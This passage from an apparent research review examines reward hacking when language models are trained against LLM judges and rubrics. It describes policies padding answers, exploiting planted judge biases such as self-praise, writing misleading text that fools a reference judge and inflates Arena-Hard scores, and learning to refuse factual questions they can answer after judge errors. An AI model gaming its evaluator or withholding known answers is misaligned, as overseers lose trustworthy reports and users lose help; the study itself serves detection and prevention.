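A better training judge reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. When GPT-5.4 was the only rater, the overall score on medical prompts fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 after training with GPT-OSS-120B. On science prompts, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

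The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the total weight, while those that require something to be absent, such as false statements, had only 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts that an answer should contain than all the ways it could be wrong or long-winded. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

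The average response also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In comparisons of checkpoints on the same prompt, responses that met more presence criteria contained more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims had almost no relation to the number of criteria met. The extra errors therefore seem to come mostly from making more claims.

The comparison without a rubric has its own bias. Its prompt defined five qualities and instructed the panel to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they penalise what training had encouraged. The size of the preference for the untrained model may therefore depend on the prompt, although all three judges preferred that model. No people compared the responses, and each policy had only one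 training run.

The effect was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria. But the policy had trained on the other rubrics, and the ratings used no rubric, so the difference in weights can't directly explain the smaller loss. A simpler explanation is that the HealthBench responses were shorter, at 3,444 characters after training.

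Instructions often include limits that would prevent this kind of padding. The rubric for a brief apology might limit the reply to 80 words. Without that limit, the policy can earn a higher reward by adding tracking instructions, refund terms and a paragraph on customer care.

### A warning sign that needs no judge

Running a panel of three large models throughout training takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how closely the policy's usual behaviour resembles its behaviour when it is given the rubric.

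1. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
2. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to each response with the rubric in view, $\ell^{\text{rubric}}$.
3. They remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same response, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
4. They average the difference over all the responses:

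$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{rubric}}\right).$$

The gap is normally negative because the responses are more likely when the policy is given the rubric. For example, if the two averages are −0.9 and −0.6, $\Delta$ is −0.3, and a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric ($e^{-0.3}$). As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without being given it, $\Delta$ moves toward zero.

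This works because the policy is already good at following a rubric it can read. On medical prompts, even the untrained model had a reference reward of 0.75 when shown the rubric, about twice the 0.38 that the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without it. Responses written with the rubric are therefore a useful target.

In all four runs, $\Delta$ tracked the reference reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, $\Delta$ stopped improving in the middle of training, while the proxy reward kept rising almost to the end. In tests on three sizes of policy, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13 points of reference reward (a point is one hundredth), compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the peak of the proxy reward. $\Delta$ therefore found a good stopping point, but stopping late lost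 little reference reward in these runs.

The self-internalization gap ($\Delta$) can't measure what a rubric omits, because its target is a response written to satisfy that rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end of training, but the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

With real judges, nobody knows in advance which bias a policy will exploit or when it will start. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL to control both (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They added 0.5 to the judge's ordinary score whenever a response had a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, a blessing, or self-praise. They then trained Qwen3-4B on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench,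 with one planted bias per run.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The researchers suggest that in the other two, it rarely produced the feature and so had little chance to learn from the bonus. In the six runs, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began earlier when the feature was about as common in good responses as in bad ones, and latest for self-praise, which at first appeared more often in bad responses. Egashira and colleagues found a similar dependence in their arithmetic experiments.

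Policies that learned to exploit a planted bias also became worse at following instructions than they were before training. On IFBench, a benchmark of precise instructions, the untrained policy scored 31.7 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. The policies that learned to exploit favoured words or a favoured format both scored 27.3, and the one that learned to praise itself scored 23.7. However, the planted bias was a fixed bonus of 0.5, which is larger and more predictable than most real biases, so real judges may do less harm.

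Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect the start of exploitation from training logs without being told which bias had been planted. An agent that compared early and late responses detected it in all six runs, and the best version's estimate of the starting step was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed it in three of the six runs. Self-praise or a repeated format may look harmless in a single response and be recognizable as a problem only when it spreads to many responses.

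### Faults to look for before training

A developer can also inspect the rubric before training. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had three experts criticise 85 rubrics and grouped the problems into eight types. The rubrics included human-written ones from AdvancedIF and model-written ones from the dataset behind RLCF. The table shows how often each type of problem occurred.

| Fault | Meaning | Human-written | Model-written |
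|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses a word such as "clear" without saying what counts | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one item | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | Requires a factual check without the facts or a method | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing or adds needless restrictions | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | Omits a requirement in the prompt | 47.4% | 36.7% |
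| Redundant | Rewards the same thing more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad responses similar scores | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | Allows a top score for superficial features | 0.0% | 13.3% |

These percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, so small differences mean little. But vague and compound criteria were much more common in the model-written rubrics that developers use for large training runs. Human experts more often added requirements the user hadn't asked for.

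Compound criteria allow the first failure that Mahmoud and colleagues found, and missing criteria correspond to the rubric omissions they describe. But a fault in a rubric doesn't always cause a problem in training. Qi and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.16) between the number of faults in a rubric and disagreement between the judge and people.

Automatic inspection of rubrics is less useful than its headline result suggests. The best model-based check for subjective wording had an F1 score of 0.925, but nearly three quarters of the rubrics had this fault, so flagging every rubric would score about 0.85. For hackability, the fault most relevant to training, the same kind of check had an F1 score of zero with both models, though very few of the rubrics were hackable.

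Rewriting a criterion can also make a judge less accurate. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes edits that seem to preserve a criterion's meaning and leave benchmark results intact, yet reduce a judge's accuracy on one kind of task by as much as 27.9%. Developers should therefore test a reworded rubric on responses to the prompts the policy will train on. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

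Another approach changes which criteria count and leaves their wording alone. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first reports the same divergence that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but in a different policy, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. On difficult HealthBench questions, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

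They then removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, since GRPO would otherwise compare scores that measured different things. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion is then no longer rewarded every time. Dropping half the criteria raised the reference score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

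Dropout helped mostly by slowing the decline. In the medical domain, the best checkpoint scored 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without it, so a developer who stopped training at the right time would have gained almost nothing from it. Repeated criteria also weaken the method. If three items express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being removed, at least one remains 87.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together worked better. Neither version corrects a judge's misreading of the criteria that remain.

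### Why errors about the best responses matter most

As a policy improves, the judge must increasingly distinguish excellent responses from good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors at the high end of the scale do the most damage.

Their argument starts from training with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, $\pi_0$. The ideal result of such training makes a response $y$ with reward $r(y)$ more likely in proportion to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$:

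$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the true quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so are the judge's scores. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response that the judge scores at $u$, the trained policy's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

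The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives high-scoring responses far more weight than low-scoring ones. With $\beta=0.1$, a perfect judge gives an average quality of 0.900. If the judge reverses the order of the top tenth of responses, the average falls to 0.890. Reversing the bottom tenth has an effect about 8,100 times smaller ($e^9$), because the trained policy almost never writes those responses. Stronger optimization makes errors at the top more harmful. With $\beta=0.02$, reversing the top tenth lowers the average from 0.980 to 0.919.

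The weight depends on the judge's score, so the most harmful mistake is a high score for a poor response, which a false positive can produce. Confusing two poor responses hardly matters if both still score low. The model makes two simplifying assumptions, that training reaches the ideal policy and that the judge's score depends only on true quality. A judge that rewards self-praise breaks the second assumption because it can give different scores to two equally good responses.

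The researchers used this argument to improve rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt, then compared two strong responses and added criteria that distinguished them. The best version repeated this step with four pairs of strong responses from a varied set of models. After training a policy with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the researchers measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred its responses to those of Qwen3-8B.

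| Rubric | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of stronger responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of strong responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The refined rubrics also delayed the decline that came with longer training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. However, scores on HealthBench and a professional finance benchmark also rose.

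Even with the improved rubrics, scores often failed to match GPT-4.1's preference between strong responses. On pairs from a strong model, they agreed with it 40.3% of the time with the first rubric and 47.9% with the best one, counting ties as errors. On pairs from a weaker model, agreement was 66.2% with the first rubric and 69.8% with the best one. The rubric refined with four less varied pairs was slightly more accurate on strong responses, at 49.2%, but produced a slightly worse policy, so accuracy on strong responses doesn't fully determine how good the trained policy is.

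The refinements could also make rubric omissions worse. In the health rubrics, the most common change, at 16.7%, was to require an explicit statement or justification, while only 6.6% of changes added a penalty or prohibition. Requiring more statements can help a judge separate two strong answers, but it also increases the policy's incentive to write longer answers.

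## Judges that reason before they score

A judge can write out an analysis of a response before scoring it. Judges that do this usually agree more closely with people or stronger models on fixed sets of responses, so they look like good candidates for supplying the reward in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale ran the closest controlled test of this on general instructions, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

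### A model in place of the true standard

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to score responses from 0 to 9, and treated its scores as the correct measure of quality. The model labelled about 164,000 responses, which the researchers used to train smaller judges. It also served as the reference judge for the policies.

The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give the standard judge's score straight away. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the standard judge's written reasoning along with its scores, a step called distillation. They then practised with GRPO, writing their own reasoning and earning a reward of

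$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the standard judge's score, $\hat s$ is the smaller judge's, and 81 is the square of the largest possible gap. A 7 in place of a 9 earns 0.95. This second stage mostly fixed formatting, since 5–10% of the distilled judges' outputs had been malformed.

The researchers then used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on about 117,000 prompts for up to 1,200 steps. As Lee and colleagues had done, they used the average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as the reward. Throughout training, the standard judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 other prompts. The training judges had learned from the same standard, so a gap between their scores and the standard judge's can't come from using different definitions of quality to train the judge and test the policy.

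### Judges that score straight away

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the standard judge fell. With larger training judges, the standard judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14B judge, which was bigger than any of the policies.

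Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with a 14B judge. One was GRPO's KL penalty, which limits how far the policy drifts during training. They trained the Llama policy with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and it hacked the reward at every weight. Even with the penalty, training still moves the policy toward responses the judge scores highly.

The other remedy was to have the standard judge write a rubric for each prompt. The 14B judge received these rubrics both in its own training and while it scored the policies, but the policies still hacked the reward. That fits the verifier failures that Mahmoud and colleagues found, in which a weak judge passed responses that did not meet the rubric. However, the judge here used the rubric as guidance for one overall score, so the experiment doesn't test judging each criterion separately.

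Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used school mathematics problems with known answers to measure the effect of judge size. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the official answer. It did no reasoning, and the reward came from the probability it gave to "yes, this is correct". The table shows the results for a policy with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training.

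| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The same policy ended at 32% accuracy when trained on the official answers, so the 7B judge did not visibly reduce accuracy in this short run, but the smaller judges clearly did. The model family also mattered. Late in training, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 76% of the wrong answers and OLMo-2-7B accepted 89%, although both are about as large as the 7B Qwen judge. The results of *QUBRIC* suggest that the benefit of size may level off among larger judges.

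### Nearly equal agreement, opposite results

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the standard judge on 738 responses, using Krippendorff's alpha. On their scale, 100 means identical scores and 0 means chance agreement. The table shows this agreement alongside the scores the standard judge later gave the trained policies.

| Training judge | Agreement with the standard judge | Policies' scores from the standard judge |
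|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Low |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.34 | High |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned without distillation | 85.99 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned without distillation | 85.10 | Low |

The judge with the highest agreement failed as a training reward. The two 4B reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than one point, but policies trained with one scored high, while policies trained with the other hacked the reward. The successful 4B judge had learned from the standard judge's written reasoning, while the other had only been rewarded for matching the standard judge's scores.

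The length of the reasoning mattered too. The standard judge can reason with low, medium or high effort, and the researchers trained an 8B judge on each kind of reasoning. The low-, medium- and high-effort 8B judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring, and their agreement was 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34. Policies trained with the low-effort judge hacked the reward most severely. Those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, but not as well as those trained with the high-effort judge. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, because the low-effort judge had about 125,000 training examples and the others about 165,000.

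An ordinary Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned but was not trained on the standard judge's scores improved the policy only slightly. A 1.7B judge with distilled reasoning delayed the decline but did not stop it. Running the reasoning judges took as many GPUs as training the policy.

### What the high scores meant

The researchers read the responses and found that the policies had got their high scores with text that misled the standard judge. The Llama policy trained with the 4B judge also scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

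That score, 89.6%, put an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Arena-Hard used a different judge (GPT-4.1), a different set of prompts, and comparisons between pairs of responses instead of individual scores, but these differences didn't expose the problem. The standard judge's prompt already told it to give very low scores to responses written to game the evaluation, and several revisions of that prompt made no difference.

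The effect varied with the prompts and the starting model. The same policy scored 39.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult general prompts, and the policies that started from the two Qwen models did worse than the Llama policy. But a Llama policy trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts, again by writing misleading text.

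"High" in the table therefore doesn't mean that the policies became better at following instructions. A likely explanation is that a small judge trained on the standard judge's reasoning also acquires its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the small judge can exploit the standard judge too. Non-reasoning judges had weaknesses that the standard judge did not share, so the standard judge's scores exposed the reward hacking. If so, distillation kept the standard judge from detecting reward hacking but did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can matter a great deal, and warn against relying on a single judge or benchmark.

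The standard judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly, a sign that was visible before anyone read the responses. A sudden improvement late in training is a good reason to read the policy's responses.

### A standard judge that does not reason

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the most similar later test, found the opposite ranking. It trained policies to write short stories. The reference judge was a Qwen3-32B model trained on votes for Reddit stories, which gave its verdicts without reasoning. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller judges learned from its verdicts. Some imitated them directly, while others reasoned first and were rewarded for matching them. The policies then learned from the judges' choices between pairs of new stories, using a version of DPO.

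At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but the non-reasoning judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average gap between the policies' best ratings was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to the higher-rated policy winning about 67% of head-to-head matchups. The 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in five of the eight comparisons, though these intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

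Training a judge for longer could also make it more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One 4B reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were trained without distillation, like the reasoning judges that failed in the earlier experiment. In both experiments, the judges that did better worked the same way as the standard judge, which used distilled reasoning in the earlier experiment and no reasoning in Raychev and colleagues'. Raychev and colleagues mention the untested possibility that their non-reasoning judges may have won partly because they shared preferences with the standard judge.

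Their follow-up checks support this doubt. A different judge, Qwen3-235B, compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred the non-reasoning judge's policy in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy began with the same line. The standard judge apparently did not penalize this repetition, though readers probably would.

Larger judges also helped here, even when they were bigger than the policy. The best judge for a 4B policy was the 14B non-reasoning one. Constraining the policy to stay close to its starting point did not help. Its best rating rose from 357 with the strongest constraint to 1,122 with the weakest, although a standard judge with blind spots might also reward a policy for moving further from its starting point.

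### Why agreement predicts so little

Accuracy can also be a poor predictor of training value for judges that do not reason. The two diverged when Zhang and colleagues changed the scoring format. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with each of 13 reward models and compared the reward models' accuracy with how much the policies improved. The rank correlation was below 0.4 for every policy and sometimes negative. This study also used another reward model as the standard.

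They give a mathematical reason why some errors do no harm and others even help. In a simplified model of training, the score (logit) that determines a response's probability changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,A(y),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $A(y)$ is its advantage without division by the standard deviation. A common response with a fairly good reward can therefore grow much faster than a rare response with an excellent one.

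Suppose a policy writes a flat but acceptable apology 30% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time, and a bad one otherwise. If the rewards are 0.8, 1 and −1 respectively, the average reward is −0.44, which gives the flat apology an advantage of 1.24 and the excellent one an advantage of 1.44. Each apology's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage. That rate is 0.372 for the flat apology and 0.014 for the excellent one, so the flat apology grows about 26 times as fast. If a judge wrongly gave the flat apology −1, only the excellent apology would become more likely.

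The judge's mistake would lower its accuracy but speed up learning. Errors about responses that score below the policy's average also matter little, since training discourages those responses anyway. Shang and colleagues therefore propose an accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse response still scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them was also below 0.4.

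They found a similar effect in instruction following when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet two constraints at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When the model met one constraint much more often than the other before training, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. The reverse happened with some pairs of constraints, so these results don't settle whether fractional or all-or-nothing rewards are better.

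Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 responses from the same collection as the judges' training data. The models that wrote these responses had not been trained against a judge. An agreement score of 89.72 on such text can't show how the judge will score the unusual text that a policy produces after hundreds of training steps.

Agreement is still useful for ruling out poor judges. In Wang's experiments, judges that were initially better at separating right answers from wrong ones were fooled less severely later, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and policy (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Those judges differed widely in accuracy, whereas the reasoning judges that led to opposite results were less than a point apart.

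### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A judge may also choose the same response as people without checking what they checked. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for advertisements with a "count limit 100". An expert, o3 and o3-mini all preferred the response whose advertisements were each under 100 characters. But o3 identified that the other response broke the limit, while o3-mini credited the preferred response for a heading containing "Under 100 Characters". A policy trained with a judge like o3-mini could learn to add the heading and ignore the limit.

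The example is also ambiguous in a way that the researchers don't discuss. "Count limit 100" could mean 100 words, and the losing response has only about 65. The expert's reason is correct under one reading of the request, so a judge that learns to reproduce the reason also learns that reading.

The researchers measured such differences by calculating the share of the experts' reasons that a judge also gave. Training a judge only on verdicts reduced this share from 25% to 21%, even as its verdicts improved. During the same training, the proportion of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also depended on matching the experts' reasons, the share of those reasons that the judge gave rose to 37%.

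They then used each judge to train a policy. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, the policy trained with the judge that had learned from reasons scored 69.1%, and the other policy scored 62.0%. On the difficult prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%. These gains suggest that supervising a judge's reasoning can help when the reasons come from people. But a misleading policy had reached 90% on Arena-Hard, so the gains would be more convincing if people had also compared the responses.

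### Checking the policy's own responses

A more direct check is to measure the judge on what the policy writes during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this on questions with known answers, recording whether each of the 25,600 responses in each run was correct. Its judge gave a probability that each answer was right, and these probabilities differed from the actual success rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for a more conventional judge. The average reward never exceeded the policy's actual accuracy, so the runs showed no sign of reward hacking. For open-ended instructions, only people can supply comparable labels.

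A small sample of human judgments can be enough to detect a large failure. After training a policy on science questions with a small judge, Xie and colleagues compared 100 of its responses with the untrained model's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained policy's response in 72 of the 100 pairs. In the 72 pairs where neither they nor GPT-4o, the reference judge, recorded a tie, the two agreed 69 times. The raters were members of the research team, and 100 pairs are too few to measure a difference of a few points. But a sample this size would probably have exposed the misleading Llama policy, because its manipulation was consistent across more than 100 responses that Liu and colleagues inspected.

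It is unknown how often other training runs produce such policies. That experiment used only one model as the standard judge, and other models may not share its flaws. The policies had at most 8 billion parameters. With stronger models, the judge may be harder to mislead, but the policy may also be better at misleading it.

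## Errors about a whole kind of question

A judge's errors can teach a policy to stop answering questions that it used to answer correctly. These refusals look like ordinary caution, so they are harder to notice than the odd text a policy usually produces when it games its judge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs on short factual questions to find out which of a judge's errors affect only the training questions and which also affect new ones.

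### A reward for "I don't know"

Each run used GRPO to train one policy, either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 750 questions from PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open, then tested it on about 750 others from the same collection. The reward was 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected it, and 0.5 if the policy said "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

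Suppose the policy writes eight replies to a question about the capital of the Roman Republic, six saying "Rome" and two saying "I don't know". If the judge accepts "Rome", GRPO gives those replies an advantage of +0.58 and the refusals −1.73. If the judge rejects "Rome", the signs reverse, and training makes refusal more likely on a question the policy can answer.

The graders differed in how much information they had. One was an answer key. Another was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model than the policies, and a third was a Qwen3.5-9B judge that was given the reference answer. Five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, also including Qwen3.5-9B, were given only the question and the policy's answer and returned a probability that the answer was correct. The last grader used the policy's own majority vote.

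At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge without the reference accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong. The policies trained with it learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policies' answers. They also tried a "key-matched" threshold, at which a judge accepts as many answers as are correct according to the answer key.

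A strict threshold forces a judge to reject correct answers. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least

$$1-\frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the right ones. On PopQA, 83% of the untrained Llama policy's answers were right, so a judge that accepts 35% must reject at least 58% of them. The judge's quality affects only which ones it rejects beyond that minimum and whether it also accepts wrong answers.

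### Errors about single answers

When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the policy tends to memorise it for that question. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of its policies' wrong answers on the training questions and 35–36% on new ones, as expected by chance.

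The 9% figure comes from comparing each judge with the others, so it leaves out errors that the judges share. About 26% of the effect carried over when measured against graders with random errors.

A grader's correct verdicts did not carry over much either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained model. The rule samples 32 answers to each question and refuses the questions on which the samples agree least, at the same rate as the trained policy. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than this rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher and those trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 higher, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

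Training with these three graders corrected 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred new questions and made 1.1 to 1.5 correct answers wrong. Training policies on their own vote also corrected some answers and made others wrong. After subtracting that effect, the better-informed graders added 0.4 to 1.2 points, or about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found, in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), that training adds little to a model's choice of what to refuse. When they used a strong confidence estimate to withhold the untrained model's answers, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84.3% for a model trained to abstain. But their trained models gained a net five correct answers per hundred questions answered. Yue and Vance penalised drift from the untrained model, which may explain why their policies'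 answers improved less.

### Twelve answers about former states

The PopQA training set contained 17 questions about the capitals of former states. The untrained Llama policy answered 12 of them correctly, but the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers at the 35% threshold, where it accepted only answers to which it gave more than a 98% chance of being right. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance.

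Yue and Vance then tested Llama on the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the Qwen judge, it refused to answer for 98% of those 187 and 1% of the 65. For example, it no longer named a capital for Yugoslavia but still named one for Kazakhstan.

With the four judges tested this way, Llama refused 89–98% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 53–82%. Strictness explains part of this loss. When Yue and Vance instead added random rejections to the answer key until the policies refused equally often overall, Llama refused 50% of these capitals and Qwen refused 19%.

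To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the rest, they replaced the judge in training with a fixed list of a judge's rejections, copied onto the training questions. They changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers.

| Source of the other verdicts | Rejected, of the twelve | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, key-matched threshold | 0 | 5% | |
| | 12 | 90% | |
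| Mistral judge, 35% threshold | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| | 12 | 97% | 76% |

The percentages are shares of the unseen former-state capitals that the policy had known. The first two rows average three runs each and the others two. At the key-matched threshold, the policy refused 0%, 1% and 13% in the runs where the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 79%, 93% and 100% in the runs where it rejected them all. Rejecting twelve answers among 750 questions was therefore enough to make the policy refuse most of a category it had known, even with a grader as lenient as the answer key.

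The policy could also be more extreme than its judge. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, while the policy it trained refused 89% and 5% of the questions. This may be because the policy can't tell which answers within a category the judge will accept. Answering would then earn an average of 0.16 on former states and 0.54 on present-day ones, while refusing earns 0.5 on both, so the policy would earn more by refusing the first category and answering the second. This can't be the whole explanation, since rejecting only four of the twelve answers still led Llama to refuse 85% of the category.

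### Why these errors spread

A grader's error can affect how the policy answers new questions if the error follows a feature that the policy can recognise in them. In another experiment, the grader rejected most correct answers to eight types of question, and about 87% of the effect on training questions carried over to new questions of those types. When the grader instead rejected answers to a random half of the questions of each type, only about 4% carried over, though that estimate is imprecise.

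In the earlier arithmetic experiments, policies escaped systematic false negatives by changing their answers. A policy can't do this when a checker rejects every answer in one domain, because it doesn't choose the questions. Egashira and colleagues note that such a checker gives the policy nothing to learn from in that domain. The result is worse in Yue and Vance's task, where the policy learns to refuse because "I don't know" earns 0.5.

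*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the difference by adding up the errors across a batch of $B$ prompts. If the errors push the parameters in unrelated directions, their sum grows only as $\sqrt{B}$, while the correct signal grows as $B$. If the errors share a direction, their sum also grows as $B$, so a larger batch doesn't remove them.

An experiment on mathematics problems estimated the cosine between the training update from altered verdicts and the update from correct ones. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, and a negative cosine means they point in opposing directions. Flipping 20% of verdicts at random left the estimate at 1.01, which is 1 within measurement error. Flipping 20% by a rule that rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest incorrect ones reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% by the same rule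 reduced it to −0.13.

That rule affected every kind of problem, whereas the questions about the twelve capitals made up 1.6% of the training questions. The verdicts on them would probably have changed the average update very little. They could still have a large effect on how the policy learned to treat former states, because it had few other training questions from which to learn about that category.

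### Withheld answers and normal-looking scores

The trained models could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" during generation, the Llama model trained with the strict Qwen judge gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused. Across all four judges, the figure was 95% for the trained Llama models and 90% for the trained Qwen models.

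The loss did not show up in accuracy or the overall refusal rate, because the judge mostly changed which questions the policy refused. At the 35% threshold, policies trained with judges refused 25.5 questions with known answers per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same overall refusal rate.

With the Qwen judge and the key-matched threshold, Llama refused to give 42% of the former-state capitals it had known, against 5% with random rejections. The loss varied from 10% to 68% across five runs, so someone who did only one run could easily have missed it. The overall results would have looked like an improvement over the default threshold, because wrong answers fell from 18 to 6 per hundred questions and the average score, computed with the correct answers, barely changed (81.7 to 81.0).

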